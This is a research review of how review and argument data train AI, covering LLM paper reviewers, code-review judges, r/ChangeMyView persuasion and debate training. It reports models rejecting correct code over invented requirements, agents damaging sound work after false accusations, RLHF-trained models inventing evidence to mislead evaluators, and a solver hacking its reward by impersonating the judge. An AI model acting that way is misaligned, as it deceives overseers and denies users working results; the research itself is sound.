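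### Whether newer models do the same

The audits of newer models don't show whether the effect persists, because they either use older reviewer models or test something other than how the author's identity affects a review.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports that author identity had no effect when Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both already old models, reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Qwen's average score was 7.44 for authors at highly ranked institutions and 7.38 for authors at invented, modest-sounding ones, and Pixtral's averages were 7.13 and 7.08. These differences of 0.7% to 0.8% are about as large as those Howell and colleagues found with far more trials, so the two studies may not conflict.

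Alharbi's models were also poor reviewers. Given only the text, they scored clear rejections and clear acceptances almost the same, between 7.0 and 7.2. They found 12.1% of the errors Alharbi had planted, or 22.2% when he told them to check the paper's claims against its evidence. Author identity didn't significantly change how many errors they found.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026, but asked them to recommend one of ten abstracts rather than review a paper. When the researchers swapped the authors, venues and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers, GPT-5.4 changed 22.4% of its choices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 24.8% and Gemini 3 Flash changed 26.9%. Five small open models changed between 33% and 63% of theirs.

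Not all of these changes show a preference for prestige. The models ran at their default settings, so they might choose differently if asked the same question twice. When Jinadu and colleagues instead gave middling papers an impressive record, GPT-5.4 and Claude chose those papers slightly less often than chance.

Leysen and colleagues tested even newer reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but varied the statement about AI use instead of the author. Saying that an AI agent had run the experiments lowered Argon's rating by 0.48 points out of 10 and Claude's by 0.19. The drops shrank to 0.32 and 0.13 when the models wrote a review first. These results show that current reviewers can mark down an identical paper because of who or what did the work, but not that they favour authors from prestigious universities.

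### Bias or inference

Howell and colleagues describe the prestige penalty as bias because the manuscripts were identical, so the university carried no information about their quality. But the model received one manuscript at a time and couldn't compare them. If papers from some institutions are better on average, a reviewer who is unsure how good a paper is could reasonably consider where it came from.

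A standard statistical model shows how much this should matter. Suppose a reviewer's reading gives an impression s of the paper's quality, with error variance τ². Papers from that kind of institution have average quality μ, with variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the best estimate is

estimate = (σ² × s + τ² × μ) / (σ² + τ²)

In Cortes and Lawrence's figures for NeurIPS 2014, the two variances are almost equal, so s and μ would each get about half the weight. If the averages for two groups of institutions differed by 0.4 points, identical papers from them should receive estimates 0.2 points apart. An audit that finds such a gap therefore can't show on its own whether it comes from prejudice or from inference.

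Inference still has problems. The assumed difference may be wrong, because the invented CVs were about tenure. An editor who sees both the score and the affiliation may also count prestige twice. Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer with doubts should examine the evidence more closely instead of lowering the rating without checking.

Ibrahim and colleagues faced the same question when they studied human area chairs at ICLR. Among 10,416 borderline papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than others with the same reviewer scores. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors and 0.2 points when there was no such preprint. If the chairs had held less prestigious authors to a stricter standard, the papers they accepted from those authors should later have done better than other accepted papers. Ibrahim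 and colleagues found no reliable sign of this in measures such as citations. The chairs may have been using prestige as a fairly accurate guide to quality, even though double-blind review is meant to prevent them from doing so.

### What the audits imply about training data

Neither Howell and colleagues nor Macharla Vasu and colleagues trained a model on reviews, so their results don't show that reviews taught the models to favour prestige. The models could have learned to do so from university rankings, news stories and biographies, which all link famous institutions with good work. In later training, human raters may also have preferred answers that defer to these institutions.

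A model trained on reviews could still learn to favour prestigious authors, even if the reviewers never saw a name. ICLR publishes the authors' identities after it makes its decisions. In 2021, area chairs accepted 55.7% of borderline papers with an author from a top institution and 45.2% of other borderline papers. A model trained to predict decisions from the published pages could lower its loss by using the affiliation, whatever the reason for the gap.

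An experiment could separate these explanations by training three copies of one base model on the same reviews and decisions. The training data would include the real affiliations for the first copy, shuffle them among the papers for the second, and omit them for the third. The researcher would then audit the copies and the original model on new papers. If the original favours prestigious institutions and all three copies do so to the same degree, the preference predates the training on reviews. If the copy trained with real affiliations favours prestigious institutions more than the copy trained with shuffled ones, it learned the link between prestige and decisions from the reviews.

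To test whether a model defers to prestige or uses it as evidence, the researcher could plant errors in the training papers and control how often they occur at each institution. In one set, papers from prestigious institutions would contain fewer errors. In the other, errors would be equally common everywhere, but reviewers would still give prestigious institutions higher scores. A model rewarded for estimating the number of errors should learn to use prestige only from the first set, while a model rewarded for matching the scores could learn to use it from either. The test papers should include both obvious errors and errors that are hard to verify. A model that uses prestige as evidence should rely on it less when the error is obvious, whereas one that simply defers would fail to penalise even an obvious error in a paper from a famous university.

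## Open-source code review

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes to it. The discussions of these proposals are a large public record of people checking one another's work. A programmer can often find out whether the reviewers were right by running the program, which isn't possible with a research paper.

A proposed change is called a pull request. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Reviewers read the changed code and comment on possible bugs, unclear logic or style, and the author revises it. Automated tests often run on the new version. This repeats until a maintainer merges the change into the project's main code or rejects it.

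Many code review comments make claims that don't depend on opinion. If a reviewer writes that a function crashes on an empty list, anyone can run it on one and see. A complaint that a name is confusing can't be tested this way, and the final decision mixes both kinds of reason. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017) cites an earlier finding that maintainers rejected only about 13% of reviewed pull requests for purely technical reasons. Merging is a weak label for correctness because a maintainer may turn down working code that the project doesn't want.

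A stored thread may also omit the evidence. The Common Pile's pull request threads leave out comments from bots, which in some projects report test results. A model trained on such a thread could see two people disagree about a bug without seeing the test result that settled it.

### How much depends on the author

Maintainers merge newcomers' changes less often than those of repeat contributors. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) covers pull requests that developers sent to projects outside their own community. Maintainers merged 68.6% of those from people submitting to a project for the first time, and 87.3% of those from people with eleven or more earlier submissions. Prior contact with the project still predicted acceptance after the researchers adjusted for differences between projects and years.

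Higher acceptance rates among experienced contributors don't show favouritism, because people learn a project's conventions and those whose changes are rejected may give up. In the three projects that *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (2018) examines, acceptance rates rose as contributors submitted more, but the rates of people with few submissions ranged from low to high. The 2017 analysis also cites work in which maintainers treated outsiders and core members equally.

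In *Gender differences and bias in open source*, Terrell, Kofink and colleagues (2017) found that maintainers accepted women's contributions more often than men's overall. But when contributors were outsiders to a project and their gender was identifiable, maintainers accepted men's contributions more often. The reversal suggests bias, although people who display their gender may differ in other ways from those who don't.

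Reviewers may not notice what influences them. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers looked at information other than the code more than they later reported. They also said they had not considered the author's gender.

The cleanest evidence of status deference comes from an experiment that varied the author's displayed job title while keeping the code and task the same. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), reviewers rated the same code more favourably under a senior title, while disclosing AI use made no such difference. The researchers estimate, only to an order of magnitude, that this bias could account for roughly a third of the extra resistance that junior engineers meet in real reviews. The rest could reflect real differences in the work.

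### Training on review comments

CodeReviewer, which Zhiyu Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early model trained on such records. It learned from code changes and reviewers' comments on them, and its tasks included commenting on new changes. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers judged systems of this generation largely by how closely their comments resembled human ones. Few of these systems reached real projects, and those that did dealt only with superficial matters.

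BLEU, a common measure of resemblance, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. If the human reviewer wrote "These imports are not used", a model that writes "These imports are used" makes the opposite claim, yet all four of its words and two of its three word pairs appear in the original. The comment "Nothing in this file calls either module" makes the right claim but shares no words with the original. Like score matching in peer review, BLEU favours a model that repeats a human's mistake.

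Khan and colleagues reviewed 104 papers and found that few evaluations involved running code. One recent exception, a benchmark called c-CRAB, turns problems that human reviewers found into executable tests, then checks whether a model's comments help a coding agent pass them.

Current automated reviewers gather information before they comment. CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer, looks up related code, runs standard checking tools and stores developers' feedback for later reviews. Lin and colleagues collected 332,693 of its comments from 239 projects and studied the 31,073 that received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, so the rejection rate for all comments is probably lower.

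Lin and colleagues then trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best reached an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for larger models given only instructions. Such a filter could spare developers many unwanted comments, but it learns to predict the group's judgment. Among comments on how easy the code would be to maintain, developers rejected 25.1% as invalid and another 31.6% because the advice, even if true, didn't fit their practices.

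### Judging whether a comment is true

*CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a false review comment. Experts examined comments from ten popular projects and kept 829 that they could confirm as right or wrong from the code and its context. Of these, 764 were right and 65 (7.8%) were wrong. This error rate doesn't describe code review in general, because a language model had already removed vague comments.

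To get more bad comments, the researchers altered 370 good ones. They reversed a statement in 130, changed the name of a function or other piece of code in 88, and moved 152 to a different place in the same pull request. The experts confirmed that each altered comment was wrong where it stood. The altered comments make up 85% of the benchmark's 435 bad comments.

The judges could search the project and run commands, but they did not see the commenter's name or any replies, so they could not rely on the commenter's status or the group's reaction. The table shows results on 359 test comments, of which 63.79% were sound.

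| Judge | Sound comments accepted | Bad comments caught | All comments called sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (trained for the task) | 98.69% | 37.69% | 85.52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.69% | 20.77% | 91.64% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.69% | 19.23% | 92.20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.07% | 12.31% | 93.04% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.69% | 11.54% | 94.99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.38% | 9.23% | 94.99% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (Sentinel before training) | 87.77% | 2.31% | 91.36% |

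Even these catch rates reflect lenient scoring, because Pan and colleagues also gave credit when a model found and fixed the error in a comment but then called the comment sound.

Sentinel learned to gather evidence through LEAP, a method in which a stronger model teaches a weaker one using information the weaker one lacks. Sentinel, the student, investigates a comment by issuing commands, such as a search for a function. At selected points the teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads what the student has seen so far, together with the experts' label, and proposes the next command. The teacher must not reveal the label or rely on anything the student hasn't seen, and a second session of the teacher checks each proposal. The student then trains to imitate the proposals that pass, makes new attempts and receives new corrections, for three rounds in all.

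In one example, a reviewer wrote that an import was unused. The student searched the version of the file from before the pull request, found no such import and was about to call the comment wrong. The teacher proposed looking at the pull request itself, which adds the import.

The training made the model better at identifying bad comments, not just more likely to reject comments. Before training, it rejected 31 of the test comments, of which only 3 were bad. Afterwards it rejected 52, of which 49 were bad. The model copied the teacher's commands, which show how to check a comment, whereas CodeReviewer copied human comments, which show only what the reviewer concluded.

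Sentinel had an advantage over the general models because its 714 training comments came from the same benchmark and contained the same kinds of alteration. It may have learned to look for reversed statements and misplaced comments, which human reviewers probably produce less often than misreadings of the code. Comparing it with a copy trained only on the labels would show how much of the gain came from learning to investigate.

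### Rejecting correct code

When models review the code itself, they usually make the opposite error and reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs with written requirements and asked whether each program met them. In one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 73.2% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix after a "no". Across all five models, the most common reason for a false rejection was an alleged error in the program's logic (48.2%), followed by a requirement the model had added itself (14.1%).

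These models are now old, and some of the programs labeled correct were not. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found that the released code for one benchmark never ran its own tests. After an audit with stronger tests, Farrag still found 79 supposedly correct programs that failed on valid inputs. In the table, the share of "correct" programs that models rejected falls as the models and labels improve. The last two rows also include Java programs.

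| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Farrag searched for defects mainly among programs that models had rejected, so the figures in the last row may be slightly too low. Even so, many apparent false alarms were real defects. In one round of checks that confirmed 39 new defects, a model had already named the fault in 29 of the programs. Rewarding models for matching the original labels would have trained them to ignore those faults.

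Over-rejection is still a problem for some models. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs, with labels confirmed by simulation. Rejection rates for the correct designs ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.4 still rejected 28.9%. Eleven of the twelve models each missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs.

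Mahmud also found that reasoning helps only if it comes before the verdict. For three models that usually gave short answers, asking for the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the logic but give the verdict first lowered accuracy by about one point. Jin and Chen's prompts all asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to change it. This order doesn't explain why asking for a fix increased rejections, though the models may have taken the request as a sign that the code needed fixing.

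A wrong rejection can also damage the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write programs and another review them and return a final version without running any code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 116 programs by Claude Opus 4.7, it repaired 3 and broke 13, which cut the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. With the roles reversed, Claude repaired 26 and broke 5.

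### Whether models side with criticism

A tendency to accept criticism could explain both sets of errors. A model with this tendency would accept false comments about code, as well as its own unfounded criticisms of correct programs.

The details of CRJudgeBench fit this explanation poorly. Reversing "These imports are not used" produces a statement that defends the code, so a model that accepts it is not siding with a critic. A comment the researchers moved may be a valid criticism in the wrong place, and a model may accept it after working out where it belongs. Pan and colleagues saw models correct a comment and then judge the corrected version.

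The prompts also favoured different answers. CRJudgeBench's prompt included the instruction that missing evidence is not proof of an error, which favours accepting a comment when the judge's search turns up nothing. Jin and Chen's longest prompt gave a model two further tasks if it answered "no" and none if it answered "yes". Comments can also be harder to judge than short programs, because a short program contains everything needed to judge it, while the truth of a comment may depend on a file elsewhere in a large project.

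Alternatively, the judges may have treated reviewers' comments as correct by default. Of the human comments the experts kept, 92% were correct, and the untrained judges called 91% to 95% of the test comments sound. The similar rates may be a coincidence, but a model could learn this default from ordinary review threads, where it would usually be accurate. It would cause errors when a model judged comments from an unreliable source.

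Differences in task and prompt therefore explain the two results better than a general bias toward criticism does. An experimenter could test this by writing four comments on the same code: a true criticism, a false criticism, a true defence and a false defence. If models accept false criticisms more often than false defences, they are biased toward criticism, but if they accept both equally often, they are inclined to believe comments of either kind.

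Models give way to criticism when someone blames them for a fault. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let coding agents finish or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a problem. The agents had no access to the facts that would have shown the work wasn't at fault, so the right response was to leave it alone and ask for evidence. Fourteen models damaged the work in 12.5% to 60.06% of runs. An accusation from someone in authority did the most harm of the kinds of pressure tested.

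These agents were also answering people who gave them work, so sycophancy or obedience may explain part of the damage. Agents sometimes damaged the work without accepting the accusation. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it in only 3.5% of runs but damaged the work in 12.5%. For two of the models, a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work reduced the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2%.

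A rule to stand firm can lead agents to dismiss valid complaints. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard coding agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When agents recorded their claims about the code before replying, this fell to between 23% and 50%. In a test of one model with valid bug reports about unfinished code, agents told to stand firm left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of the reports, whereas the agent that recorded its claims attempted a fix for all eleven.

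## Argument forums and debates: training models to persuade

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion with their reasons for it, and others argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. A bot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. The deltas identify which comments changed the poster's mind, information that code review threads seldom provide even though they end in a merge or a rejection.

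A developer could train a model on these awards, since each one marks an argument that worked on a particular reader. But a delta shows only that the reader's view shifted, and a poster who was right at the start can award one to a clever but bad argument. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that the poster alone decides whether to give the award, and that it probably misses smaller shifts in belief. Posters can also give the same award for reversing their view completely or for conceding a good point.

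### What earns a delta

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied more than 20,000 discussions from the forum's first years. Even in discussions with at least ten replies from challengers, about 70% of posters awarded no delta.

In discussions with ten or more challengers, each of the first two was three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The same pattern held among people arguing on the forum for the first time, so it doesn't just reflect experienced users replying first. Some back-and-forth with the poster was also associated with success, but after five rounds challengers had almost no chance.

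Posts that attracted more challengers were more likely to end in a delta. Posters may have conformed to the larger group, or more challengers may have brought more kinds of argument. To separate the two explanations, Tan and colleagues compared threads that followed a single line of argument and had the same number of replies. Threads with one challenger ended in a delta more often than threads with several, which counts against conformity. However, weak opening arguments may have attracted the extra challengers.

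They also paired each winning argument with a losing one that answered the same post in similar words, and trained a simple classifier to pick the winner. Choosing the longer opening reply was right about 60% of the time. Measures of vocabulary overlap between the reply and the post reached 65%, and stayed nearly as accurate after the researchers cut both replies to the same length. Winning replies shared fewer content words with the post, which suggests they raised something new. They also contained more links and used calmer language.

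One pair of replies answered a post arguing that drivers should choose their own speed. The losing reply asked how courts would assign blame after a crash. The winning reply described coming up at 65 miles per hour behind a driver doing 40. Neither reply gave any figures on crashes.

Tan and colleagues make no causal claims and did not check whether the winning arguments were true. New information and links may well be more common in sound arguments, but length and early arrival have little to do with truth. A model trained to predict deltas would still become more accurate by learning all of these patterns.

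In 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for several months, also using deltas to measure success. In their draft results, these comments earned deltas at several times the rate of human comments. Critics condemned the study because users had not agreed to take part and because some comments claimed invented identities, including that of a rape survivor. The researchers decided not to publish. Their measure did not distinguish between deltas earned with invented life stories and those earned with sound arguments.

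### Upvotes as training labels

Any reader can vote on a comment, so votes supply far more labels than deltas. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues used votes to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, including about 42,000 pairs from r/ChangeMyView. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of people during preference training.

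Early comments collect more votes because more people see them. The dataset therefore uses pairs in which the later comment has the higher score, and labels that comment as preferred. This removes the advantage of posting early, but Reddit shows scores publicly, so earlier votes can still influence later ones. The Stanford team acknowledges this and warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

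Onlookers cast most of the votes, so these labels reward comments that appeal to an audience. They need not reward sycophancy, because a comment can score well by contradicting the person it answers.

As in Wikipedia's deletion debates, early votes may reflect quality as well as herding. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, separated the two by assigning the first vote at random. On a news site similar to Reddit, they gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

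In Taylor (2013), a *Science* paper on social influence bias, one artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote a comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough corrective upvotes to cancel the effect. At least part of the upvote's effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment, and the upvote did not seem to attract a friendlier kind of voter. The upvote's effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or IT.

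A boost of this size can reverse a training label. Suppose two comments would have finished with scores of 12 and 10. If the weaker one receives a stray early upvote and gains 25%, it finishes at 12.5 and becomes the preferred comment, provided it was posted later. The Stanford team suggests training only on pairs in which one score is much higher, for example double the other, because such pairs give a stronger signal. This filter would also exclude labels that a 25% boost had reversed, but it would not exclude the occasional comment whose early luck grew into a much larger lead.

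### Making wrong answers convincing

Suppose a model's answers are correct with probability c, and an evaluator approves of correct answers with probability a and of wrong ones with probability b. The model's approval rate is then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Training on approval can raise c, a or b. If c rises, the model is right more often. If a rises, its correct answers have become easier to recognise, and if b rises, it has become better at making wrong answers look correct. On a hard task, b may be the easiest of the three to raise.

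Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually comes through a reward model. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and once with one based on general chatbot preferences. A second small model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which approximated how the study's evaluators checked code.

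People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question or ten per program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
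| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval came from a higher b. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

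When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models are old and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may differ for current models or evaluators with more time.

### Adding an opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise models with more knowledge than their judge. Two copies of a model defend different answers and the judge picks a winner, so each copy can improve its chance of winning by exposing the other's mistakes.

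Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates. The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. A program checked their quotations against the story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, gave a probability for each answer.

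Arnesen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. It then debated copies of itself, producing two alternative speeches at each turn. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech and scored the speech by the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side. They then used a variant of DPO to train the model toward the higher-scoring speech. For comparison, they trained a persuader in the same way but with no opponent, a format they call consultancy. They assigned this persuader the wrong answer half the time. Neither kind of training used the correct answers as a reward.

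Both models became more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the lone persuader convinced the judge about half the time, up from 36%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with the debaters but did not reliably change with the lone persuader.

An example shows why an opponent can make this difference. Suppose the story supports the right answer with a strength of 3 and the wrong one with a strength of 1, and the judge accepts a lone persuader's case if it seems stronger than 2. At first the judge accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one. Then the persuader discovers a confident tone that adds 2 to the apparent strength of any case, so the cases seem to have strengths of 5 and 3, and the judge accepts both. In a debate, both sides would adopt the tone, and the right answer would still win by 2. To gain an advantage,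 a debater needs something its opponent can't copy, and good quotations are easier to find for the answer the story supports.

The speeches changed as this account predicts. By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The lone persuader quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant. The debater's skills also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the persuader's did.

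However, most of debate's overall advantage came from letting the judge read both sides, as the next table shows. The accuracies are averages over several stages of training, and the first three rows all use the model trained as a lone persuader.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
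| A debate | 77% |

Debates with only one speech per side produced equally accurate verdicts, so the debaters' rebuttals apparently added little. Quotations were also unusually valuable because the judge could not read the story. An opponent might help less when the judge has all the evidence.

### What longer training does

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case with competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better.) A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved problems, and a weaker frozen model judged the solutions. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. If the judge voted for the solution in six of eight samples, the solver earned a reward of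 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and about 90% of its answers did this by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%. The steadiness matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who lacks correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

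The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Such tricks cancel out only if both sides can use them, but here the critic always attacked and spoke last. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words. Even then, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions almost stopped doing so, because it got no reward for conceding. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

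The same model therefore learned to solve problems better in one role and to argue unfairly in the other. A separate test showed how much knowing the truth differs from persuading someone of it. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge rated highest. This lowered accuracy on programming questions, but adding a critic prevented the drop. Also selecting the most damaging critiques, to approximate training the critic, brought no significant further gain. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however,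 critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. The results may differ because of the amount of optimisation. Choosing the best of twenty solutions gives a solver little chance to find errors that a fixed critic misses, whereas thousands of training steps could lead the solver to them. Arcadia's experiment also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from training the critic.

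A critic can also make a judge less careful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debaters and weaker judges on code and logic puzzles, without training any of them. A critic helped the judge recognise wrong answers in three pairs but made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers. In those two pairs, judges checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it.

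### Human judges

People seem to benefit from hearing two sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers asked people which of two statements was true before and after reading a debate. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After a debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single persuader, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

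Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and so provides no real evidence of transfer. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried panels of several judges. Combining people's verdicts by weighted vote after a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among similar judges was less reliable. Judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, even though those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of more varied judges.

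## Rewarding agreement: consensus statements and Community Notes

Debate training rewards a model for persuading a judge, while two other systems reward text that people on opposing sides can accept. Google DeepMind trained models to write statements that a divided group would endorse, and the social network X uses agreement between rival groups to decide which corrections to show beneath posts.

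### Writing a statement the whole group can accept

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in 746 small groups. The researchers wrote 152 questions about British policy, such as whether the government should tax unhealthy food, and used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to generate thousands more. Each group member wrote a short opinion on a question. The model drafted statements for the group based on all the opinions, and the members rated each draft from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

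Bakker and colleagues used these ratings to train two models. They fine-tuned Chinchilla on drafts with an average quality rating of at least 6, ignoring the agreement ratings at this stage so that the model would keep producing a variety of positions. They also trained a reward model to predict how strongly a person would agree with a draft, given that person's written opinion. Then they repeated the cycle with the improved models.

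Given a new question and a new set of opinions, the first model writes 16 drafts and the reward model predicts each member's approval of each one. A social welfare function, a formula that economists use to combine individual benefits into one figure, turns the predictions into a score for the group:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted approval, n is the number of people, and α sets how much low approvals count. When α is 0, the score is the average. As α grows, the score approaches the approval of the least satisfied person. Suppose three people would give one draft 7, 7 and 2, and another draft 5, 5 and 5. The first draft has the higher average (5.3 against 5), but the second scores higher when α is large. The choice of α did not reliably change how much the groups agreed, and the main version used the average.

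More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the trained system's statements to those of a model that was only prompted. When a question had divided a group, at least one draft won everyone's agreement in 41% of cases. Bakker and colleagues also left some members' opinions out of the input without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the drafts 0.47 points less than the others did, but rated the drafts' quality about the same. The model was therefore drawing on what that group had written, not just producing pleasant generalities.

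Most of the questions had no factual answer, because the researchers chose issues on which well-informed people might reasonably disagree. But opinions on these issues often contain factual claims. In a discussion of speed limits, one participant argued that lower limits would reduce pollution and road deaths. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate and recommended teaching drivers about fuel use and pollution. It left out the claim about deaths, which evidence could have tested. Bakker and colleagues did not train the model for factual accuracy, and they warn that its statements could contain false information.

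### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) added a round of criticism. Participants rank the first drafts, write private criticisms of the winner, and then rank a set of revised drafts. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments had 5,734 participants.

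To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers divided 439 participants into 75 groups and had one member of each group write its statement. These mediators earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a round of criticism in this comparison.

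The process also changed what people thought. The gap between the share of a group that supported a proposal and the share that opposed it widened by about eight percentage points on average, so the groups ended up less evenly split. In a comparison condition, people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change, so learning what others thought does not alone explain the convergence.

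The statements reflected minority views. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, participants moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

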